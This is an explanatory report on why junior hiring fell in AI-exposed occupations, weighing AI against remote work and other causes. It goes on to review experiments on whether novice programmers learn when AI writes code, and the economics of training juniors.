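Age separates these causes less well than the table suggests. When firms stop hiring but keep their staff, people looking for a first job suffer most, whatever made the firms stop. Such a freeze could also widen the gap between exposed and other occupations, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at jobs that do not require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both.

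The glut is the easiest cause to test. It would raise unemployment and lower starting pay, but would not reduce the number of young people in work. Payroll records show that the number of young developers has fallen, and that starting pay for young new hires has no obvious relationship with AI exposure. A glut can therefore explain part of the unemployment among computer science graduates, but not the loss of jobs.

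### When the fall began

Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. A firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave, so they regard the fall in employment after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the delayed result of an earlier hiring freeze. Morgan Frank and colleagues also dated the decline in AI-exposed jobs to early 2022, using unemployment records and LinkedIn profiles, according to The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline*.

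The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compares quarterly job postings from 2018 to 2025 for occupations more and less exposed to AI. The two groups began to separate before 2022, with no clear change of pace afterwards, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were the cause, they should have moved together until late 2022 and then separated. Within the exposed occupations, junior postings showed no clear trend relative to senior ones.

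That last result seems to contradict the study by Westby and colleagues, who found a 15 per cent fall in junior developer postings relative to senior ones. Both teams used Lightcast postings, but the New York Fed pooled all exposed occupations and relied on Lightcast's own junior and senior labels, while Westby and colleagues looked only at developers and used the years of experience employers asked for. Junior developer postings could have fallen relative to senior ones even if junior postings in other exposed jobs had not. Central bank economists also disagree about postings in general. In a Dallas Fed analysis, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Smith (2026) sees some effect. Two thirds of the Texas firms that the Dallas Fed surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

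In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford team of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepts part of the objection about dates. When they allow for each firm's overall growth, the fall among young workers in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that exposed occupations were on a different path before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by mid-2026 relative employment had fallen about 17 points further. The researchers argue that a correction after the pandemic boom should have stopped once the gain was gone.

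This is a good argument against a temporary correction as the cause, but not against a lasting cut in hiring. A lasting cut keeps reducing the number of workers aged 22 to 25 for about four years, so one made in 2022 could still have been widening the gap in June 2026, but not for much longer. Further widening in 2027 would be better evidence of a newer cause.

### Comparing occupations by AI exposure

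Most studies of the question use a difference-in-differences design, in which researchers score each occupation for AI exposure and check whether junior hiring fell further where the score is higher. If junior hiring falls by 20 per cent in exposed occupations and by 5 per cent in the others, they attribute the extra 15 points to exposure. This method removes the effect of anything that affected all occupations equally. But it wrongly counts as an effect of AI anything else that reduced hiring more in exposed occupations, which have much in common besides AI because they are mostly office jobs done on a computer by people with degrees.

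Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many of these studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. They use 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires has fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week of work from home.

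The rankings of 683 occupations by AI exposure and by remote-work exposure have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top of both, and electricians and caretakers rank near the bottom.

Their model shows why an employer might hire fewer juniors when people work from home. The value of a junior to the firm is

V_J = (s + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ).

Here *s* is the value of what the junior produces in a year, minus their wage and the cost of the seniors' help. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior, *r* is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

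Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is $10,000, λ is 25 per cent, V_S is $200,000, *r* is 5 per cent and δ is 20 per cent. The junior is then worth (10,000 + 50,000) / 0.50, or $120,000. If remote work adds $5,000 a year to the cost of supervision and slows promotion to 20 per cent a year, the junior's value drops to (5,000 + 40,000) / 0.45, or $100,000. Firms in the model hire juniors in proportion to that value, so they hire a sixth fewer. AI that did some of the junior's work would also lower *s*, and more expensive credit would raise *r*. Remote work, AI and higher credit costs would all reduce junior hiring, so a fall in hiring is not enough to show which of them caused it.

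### How an omitted variable misleads

Suppose remote work cuts the junior share of hires by 4 points wherever people can work from home, and AI has no effect at all. Ten occupations are divided like this:

| | Can be done from home | Cannot be done from home |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure | 4 occupations, each down 4 points | 1 occupation, no change |
| Low AI exposure | 1 occupation, down 4 points | 4 occupations, no change |

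A researcher who ignores remote work finds an average fall of 3.2 points in the high-exposure occupations and 0.8 points in the low-exposure ones, and concludes that AI caused the 2.4-point difference. Comparing occupations within each column correctly gives an effect of zero. But that comparison depends on the two occupations that break the pattern, so it is less certain than one would expect from the number of occupations.

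Lambert and Schindler do the same with real data, using exposure scores that vary continuously. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires from 2017–2019 to 2023–2025 associated with one more standard deviation (a measure of spread) of exposure. For remote-work exposure, financial analysts are about one standard deviation above the average and construction carpenters about one below.

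| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |

Occupations with one standard deviation more AI exposure have, on average, 0.71 standard deviations more remote-work exposure. An AI estimate that doesn't account for remote work should therefore be about 0.41 + 0.71 × 1.42, or 1.42 points, of which 1.01 come from remote work. They found 1.34, which is slightly lower because their estimates give more weight to occupations with more hires. In job postings, the AI effect disappears when they account for remote work.

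The remaining AI effect of 0.41 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error also includes an effect of about 1.1 points. The result is stronger evidence that remote work matters than it is evidence that AI has no effect.

Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had actually offered remote jobs in 2021 or 2022. The junior share of new hires at these firms later fell about one point more than at firms with similar exposure that had not offered any. They had no equivalent measure of which firms used AI. Their main result holds when they leave out computer occupations, and in most of the separate country estimates. In one set of British estimates, though, AI and remote work both predicted fewer junior hires.

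They do not claim to have ruled out a large effect of AI on jobs. Their data end in 2025, when agents were only just becoming dependable, and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring. Developers rank very high on both AI exposure and remote work, so the results separate the effects of the two mainly through other occupations. AI may have affected developers more than it affected financial analysts.

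### The Stanford team's tests

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations using the ADP payroll records behind the 19 per cent gap. The table shows how much further employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row after the first compares occupations that are similar in some other respect.

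| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Remote work, by Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect, since it comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and does not distinguish young workers from older ones. But rates have since stabilised and fallen, while the gap has kept growing.

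The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so over-hiring by technology companies and the tax change cannot explain it. However, a test that leaves out developers cannot show why developers lost jobs. For example, technology companies could have cut junior developers because they had hired too many, while AI reduced the hiring of receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the sharp fall among young developers to "various factors" in their note on timing.

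The Stanford results on remote work conflict with Lambert and Schindler's. The gap remains even among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which is also evidence against offshoring as the only cause. When the Stanford team applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. One possible reason for the conflict is that the Stanford team defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority level derived from job titles and work history.

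Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The Stanford team cites research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, possibly because a task that a manager can describe in writing to someone at home is also easier to hand to an AI agent.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might be common enough at work for one to be detectable. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They found some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available. Their data cover graduates in all subjects, so a rise among computer science graduates alone could be too small to notice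 in the overall figures.

The most serious difficulty for the AI explanation is that controlling for the share of workers with a degree cuts the estimated gap by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other, where the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. If something else made employers less keen on young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education, the smaller estimates are nearer the truth. But AI is particularly good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the share of workers with a degree may partly reflect which jobs AI can do. In that case, controlling for it removes some of AI's real effect.

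In occupations where over 70 per cent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The evidence for an AI effect is therefore clearer for clerks than for graduate professions, which include most software development.

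The Stanford team also concedes that the gap is much larger in ADP's data than in the American Community Survey, perhaps partly because the government changed how it weights the survey. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points, but is still far smaller than ADP's.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is a more direct design than scoring occupations. Its main weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. If fast-growing technology companies adopt AI first and also over-hired in 2021, they will cut more jobs than other firms even if AI has no effect.

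Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to introduce or run generative AI in its work. In the May 2026 version, they searched almost 200 million American job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the matches that were really such jobs. The 10,433 adopters they found are 3.7 per cent of the 281,111 firms but have 16 per cent of the employees.

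Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. A comparison of juniors with seniors inside each firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, gave about the same result after allowing for trends in each industry.

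Junior employment again fell because adopters hired less. Relative to other firms, they hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, and about one fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80 per cent reduction in hiring because they compare it with an average of 5.06 junior hires per quarter. That average appears to cover all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a drop of four is closer to 27 per cent. The smaller percentage also fits better with a 9 per cent fall in junior employment.

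The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the adopters had advertised an AI job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior tasks and cut hiring in advance. This is possible, but hiring could also have fallen before adoption because something else made these firms cut back.

A second comparison aligns firms by the date of their first AI posting, which addresses part of this problem. Junior employment shows no unusual trend before the posting, begins to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. Only firms that had adopted AI by early 2023 could be followed for that long, so the 8 per cent figure applies only to early adopters.

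Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether interest rates or over-hiring could explain the fall. Between 2015 and 2021, unexpected rises in interest rates did not make the firms that later adopted AI shrink more than other firms. If over-hiring were the cause, the adopters should have expanded their junior staff unusually fast during the boom, but they did not. These tests do not cover remote work, which is a considerable gap because remote work could reduce junior hiring at the same firms without affecting seniors.

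The best evidence in their study that AI caused the fall may be the tasks listed in job adverts. In postings from about 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior adverts from firms that adopted AI than in those from other firms, even within the same occupation. Senior adverts showed no such change. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, but remote work would not obviously explain this pattern.

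The study counts firms that use AI but have never advertised a job of this kind as non-adopters, which would make the measured effect too small. The effect could also be too large, because other firms may hire the juniors that adopters don't. If adopters hire ten fewer juniors and other firms hire those ten instead, the difference between the groups is 20 jobs, although the economy has lost none. Neither design can therefore measure the total number of junior jobs that AI has removed.

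Evidence from Denmark is less alarming. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked large surveys of workers' AI use to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, it found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against large early losses among people who used AI at work, but a study of workers' earnings and hours misses people who were never hired. The study period also ended before coding agents became dependable.

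In neighbouring Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) did find a gap by age. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, they estimate that employment of 22 to 25 year olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. An American tax rule is unlikely to have caused this decline or the simultaneous fall in the junior share of hires in four countries.

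Employers rarely report cutting jobs because of AI. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. But a survey that counts each firm once can miss a change at a few large employers, and a manager who leaves a junior post empty may not think of it as a job cut.

### Which explanations survive

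AI has probably added to the fall in junior hiring, especially since 2024, but it probably did not start it. Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation, since it also explains why juniors lost more than seniors and why this happened in several countries. For young developers in particular, over-hiring and the tax change remain plausible causes of the early fall. None of these studies estimates how many developer jobs were lost to each cause, so a precise percentage for AI's share would be a guess.

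The tests in the middle three columns mostly concern young workers in all exposed occupations. The last column gives a judgement about young developers.

| Explanation | Could it have begun by spring 2022? | Does it explain losses outside technology? | Does it hold up beside the other causes? | Role for young developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No, but it fits the growth since 2024 | Yes | Partly: it shrinks sharply beside remote work in CV data and beside education in payroll data | Probable, mainly later |
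| Interest rates | Yes | No, the most sensitive jobs are the wrong ones | No | Possible early on |
| Over-hiring | Yes | No | No: adopters had no unusual junior boom | Plausible early on |
| US tax change | Yes | No | No: juniors also lost ground abroad | Plausible early on |
| Remote work | Yes | Yes, except in jobs done in person | Yes in CV data, weakly in payroll data | Probable |
| Offshoring | Yes | Not in jobs done in person | No direct test | Unknown |
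| Glut of graduates | Yes | Only for unemployment | No: the number of jobs fell too | Adds to unemployment |

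## Testing whether people still learn when AI writes the code

Whatever reduced junior hiring, beginners who find jobs now learn while using AI. Productivity experiments don't measure how much people learn, because participants keep the tool throughout and researchers score only the finished work. In a learning experiment, researchers take the tool away before testing everyone.

Suppose two trainees each build a page that lists unpaid invoices. One takes an hour without AI, and the other takes 20 minutes with it. A productivity experiment would measure only how long they took. A learning experiment would also test whether each trainee could find the fault in a broken version of the page. If only the one who worked without AI can find it, the other finished 40 minutes sooner but learned less.

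The test should cover reading code, finding faults in it and explaining the concepts behind it, because developers need these skills to judge code. Writing code from memory is a poorer measure, since developers can quickly look up forgotten syntax.

Researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), which lets them compare tests with different scales. If one group is 0.3 SD ahead, its average member scores higher than about 62 per cent of the other group. Smaller differences take more people to detect. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d SD, which means 25 people for 0.8 SD but about 180 for 0.3 SD. Experiments with programmers often have fewer than 30 people in each group, so they can easily miss a moderate effect.

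### Learning a new library with a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for coding, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. The participants had to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before.

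Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, code reading and debugging.

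The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, which the paper mislabels as 17 per cent; the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

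AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them by themselves were practising what the quiz tested. This plausibly explains the gap, but the experiment did not test it separately.

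Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less. Press reports have nevertheless called them junior, and the paper is mainly concerned with novice workers. At every level of experience, people without AI scored higher on average. The study is therefore good evidence about developers who are picking up a new tool, but only indirect evidence about beginners, who have to learn programming itself.

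Keeping AI away from the comparison group was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, a study may underestimate any effect of AI because some people in the comparison group are using it too.

### Six ways of using the assistant

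Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
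| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | Kept asking AI to find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so mental effort was apparently what helped.

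The participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked it about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The groups are also tiny, with the 86 per cent score coming from two people. The results therefore don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

Delegation was the only pattern that saved much time, about three and a half minutes compared with the average without AI. Until their code worked, the two people with the best scores had done almost the same thing as those who delegated, so an employer who saw only the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

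### Understanding one's own program

A person may learn little about programming in general and still understand the program they have just made. Balepur and colleagues tested this understanding in their tic-tac-toe experiment with 54 students. Half had an agent and the other half had a chatbot limited to short examples, so there was no group without AI. After making the game, the students answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts from it.

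| Question | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users averaged 67 per cent across the four kinds of question, and chatbot users 84 per cent. The widest gap was in recognising their own code, where guessing would give 50 per cent. That is partly a test of memory, since people tend to recognise lines they typed. The 23-point gap in explaining what a piece of code was for is better evidence that agent users understood the code less well.

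The groups were almost equally good at predicting the effect of a change, an important skill for maintaining a program. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding the code.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent scored about 4 points higher out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' model divides it into three parts:

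- Agent users started from a better first game, which was worth 17.7 points.
- Their weaker comprehension cost them 20.4 points.
- Everything else added 6.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This breakdown is less certain than the basic comparison because the researchers assigned the AI tools at random but could not assign comprehension. Some unmeasured ability may have helped students both answer the questions and extend the game.

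Agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on comprehension, compared with 62 per cent for those who accepted changes without reviewing them. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the web programming quiz beforehand, yet their average comprehension score was still below that of chatbot users. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64 per cent, whereas the people who asked for explanations about Trio scored high. The six may have asked because they were already lost.

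Students in the agent group rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, yet they still preferred the agent for future tasks.

### What students remember after two days

Low test scores can mean that people never learned the material or that they forgot it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave students the same recall test twice, 48 hours apart, to distinguish the two. They analysed the results of 55 computer science students in Sydney, nearly all with no more than a year's experience of the C language. The students had 30 minutes to do three short exercises in C. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other used Google with its AI features switched off.

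| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall test straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall test after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Students who could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Average time spent | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

Neither group forgot much in two days, so the ChatGPT users must have taken in less to begin with. The recall test covered both general concepts and details of each student's own solution, so part of the gap reflects how well students remembered their own programs.

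The web-search group also spent almost 50 per cent longer on the exercises, which alone might explain why they remembered more. The ChatGPT users might have caught up by studying their code for the eight minutes they had saved. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) mentions a study of Chinese secondary students that fits this explanation. AI lowered exam scores mainly among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students did just as well.

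In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates the same 35-minute limit to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gain lasted among those who mostly asked for explanations. It appeared to vanish among those who had AI write the essay, though they were only 9 per cent of the AI users.

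Ordinary AI does not always reduce learning, and the time people spend cannot fully explain why it sometimes does. The two groups who learned Trio spent about the same amount of time, but the group with AI learned less. One possible reason for the different results is that people can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation but need practice to learn debugging.

### Trials of AI designed to teach

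The largest trial covers applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics, not programming in particular. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects such as statistics and machine learning, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including tutors that set practice problems and coaches that asked students questions. A random draw decided which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term. The researchers then compared the two groups by how much their exam results had changed from earlier years, using exams that students took without AI.

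Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the classes with the new tools, enough to move an average student above about 63 per cent of the comparison group. The plausible range is wide (0.06 to 0.59) because the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students, and only 44 classes, counted once per term, provided exam results. The trial also cannot show which features of the tools helped. Students in the comparison classes presumably used ordinary chatbots at home, so the result is best read as the benefit of well-designed AI over what they would have done anyway.

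*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial that taught Python at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had an AI tutor that, before helping, asked what they had tried. Students could not paste code and had to solve each problem before moving on.

Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on signs such as how many serious attempts the student had needed on earlier ones. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out some who dropped out or were suspected of cheating. The trial shows that the tutor's design matters, but because both groups had the tutor, it doesn't show whether students would have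 learned more or less without AI.

AI teaching materials do not always help. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated animations of running code with written explanations in introductory courses at Delft and Toronto. The animations improved scores on exercises done immediately afterwards at Delft but not at Toronto, and had no detectable effect on final exam scores at either university.

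Students' opinions about AI are a poor substitute for testing what they learned. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that beginners found a programming tutor helpful during a four-week trial, but the study relied mainly on surveys and did not establish whether they learned more. In the essay experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

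### Withheld solutions, explanations and practice

Teaching tools often withhold complete solutions, make learners explain their thinking, or have them practice running and debugging code. A few trials help separate the effects of these features.

In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University tested a teaching system it had built. Three groups of students practised algorithm problems using the same underlying model, and a week later took a test with two new problems. Experts judged whether each student had properly implemented the right algorithm.

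| AI used in practice | Students | Average test score | Mastered both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 3 |
| Tutor that withheld complete solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 2 |
| The same restriction, with a built-in workspace for running and debugging code | 19 | 68.0 | 7 |

Students with the workspace mastered significantly more problems than those with the plain tutor, but did not do reliably better than those with the ordinary chatbot. The differences in average score could be due to chance. Only 54 of the 140 students recruited finished, partly because some already knew the material. But students with the tutor that only withheld solutions had the lowest average score, so refusing to give answers is probably not enough by itself.

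A tutor that withholds solutions can also be unhelpful. One student in the Sydney experiment asked ChatGPT for hints and questions instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise.

Requiring an explanation looks more promising. *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which researchers switched off the AI and then asked beginners to repair a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

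| Earlier access to AI | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 26 |
| Only when students could explain what they intended to do | 16 of 26 |
| Unrestricted | 6 of 26 |

The explanation rule seems to have prevented most of the harm, though students under it did no better than those who had never used AI. With 26 people in each group, the difference between 16 and 6 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 18 and 16 could easily be.

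Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners away from simply getting answers and let others use the same AI freely. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results. Good advice may therefore help people learn less than a tool that makes them think before it helps them.

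Bassner and colleagues tested the other exception, a programming tutor that gave advice but no solutions. Its users learned no more than people with an ordinary chatbot. According to Mayr, both groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated than students without AI, but neither group learned more. Mayr also describes a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners who had used an AI code generator did no worse on later tasks without it. These results make it unlikely that AI always harms learning, but the tools were older and may have left more of the work to the learner.

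### Short sessions, old models and skills that may matter less

A 17-point loss after an hour with a new library may not predict the effect over the years it takes to become a developer. The loss could grow if each new skill depends on earlier ones, or disappear as people meet the same ideas again in later work. Longer trials are less common. Chung and colleagues cite a review that includes 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning, only 13 of which lasted more than eight weeks. Their trial and the one by Li and colleagues are long enough to show that gains from well-designed AI can last to the end of a course, but neither measures how months of ordinary use of a coding agent affect a developer's skills.

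To test whether people still learn when AI writes the code, a study could follow new developers for a year. It would randomly assign some to unrestricted AI agents and others to agents that require an explanation first, then test everyone without AI every three months. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups would take about 360 people, more juniors than most companies hire. Existing experiments with programmers leave out the senior colleague who reviews a beginner's work, so they provide little evidence about training at work.

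The models in these experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, are also far behind the best models of December 2026. However, GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both Trio tasks, so a better model would not have made it much easier to avoid thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people have even less to do. But newer models can give better explanations, and some products now have a learning mode, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. The effect on learning probably depends more on whether people use an agent, a chat assistant or a learning mode than on how capable the model is.

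The most fundamental objection is that the lost skills may no longer matter. One student in the tic-tac-toe experiment asked what the point of learning all this was when AI could build it. The student has a good case when it comes to remembering a library's exact commands, which is partly why the Trio quiz had no code-writing questions.

The usual reply is that people need to read code, understand its concepts and find its faults to check AI's work. The Trio quiz tested these skills, and debugging suffered most. A person who has always let AI fix errors may be least able to help when AI cannot fix one.

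How much this matters depends on how many faults AI leaves. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a year, of which 50 are faulty. A reviewer who catches two thirds of the faults misses about 17, and one who catches half misses 25. If better models reduce the faulty changes to 10, the reviewers miss about three and five, so the stronger one catches only about two more, instead of about eight. But if cheaper code also leads the company to make five times as many changes, there are 50 faults again, and the difference returns to about eight.

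Agents already run tests and correct many of their own errors, and a second AI can review the first one's code. If AI review becomes good enough to find nearly everything a skilled person would, the reply becomes much weaker. Until then, the faults that reach a human reviewer will tend to be the ones AI has missed, and finding them may take more skill than finding the routine errors juniors used to practise on.

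## Training juniors when AI does the beginner's tasks

If beginners can no longer practise on routine errors, they need another way to become skilled, and somebody has to pay for it. Employers used to recover much of the cost of training from the work juniors did while they learned. When AI does that work, a firm can lose money on training even though the firm and the junior together would gain from it.

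### Why firms may train too few people

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful everywhere, because rivals can hire the workers away once they are trained. Programming is largely such a skill. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers got round this by giving juniors work that earned money while they learned. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it recovers its costs before the associate can leave.

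In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how AI affects this bargain. Juniors can't afford to buy training and can't make a binding promise to pay for it later, so they do simple work in exchange. AI now does that work at almost no cost, which leaves juniors with little to offer, as Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

An example with invented figures shows how this can stop a firm from hiring. A junior trains for one year, then works for one year as a skilled developer. The first-year wage is $80,000, and in an ordinary job elsewhere the junior could earn the same amount and produce work worth that much. Seniors spend $30,000 worth of their time teaching the junior.

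Once trained, the developer is worth $200,000 a year to a rival and $230,000 to this firm, because they know its system. Competition pushes the second-year wage to $200,000, and the developer still has an even chance of leaving. In the first year, the junior's simple work was worth $120,000 before AI, but with AI the junior adds only $20,000.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's work in the first year | +$120,000 | +$20,000 |
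| Junior's wage | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Seniors' time | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Firm's expected profit in the second year | +$15,000 | +$15,000 |
| **Firm's total** | **+$25,000** | **−$75,000** |
| Junior's gain in second-year pay | +$120,000 | +$120,000 |
| **Firm and junior together** | **+$145,000** | **+$45,000** |

With AI, the firm doesn't hire the junior, although training would leave the two of them together $45,000 better off. The junior would gain by giving up $75,000 of first-year pay in return for $120,000 more in the second year, but few people can live on $5,000 a year. A bank is unlikely to lend the junior the rest, since it can't repossess a skill. Poaching makes the problem worse, but the firm would still lose $60,000 if every trained developer stayed.

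Lower pay after training would solve the problem in theory. If the developer stayed for a second year at $120,000, the firm would gain $20,000 and the developer $40,000. But a rival would offer $200,000, so the contract would have to prevent the developer from leaving.

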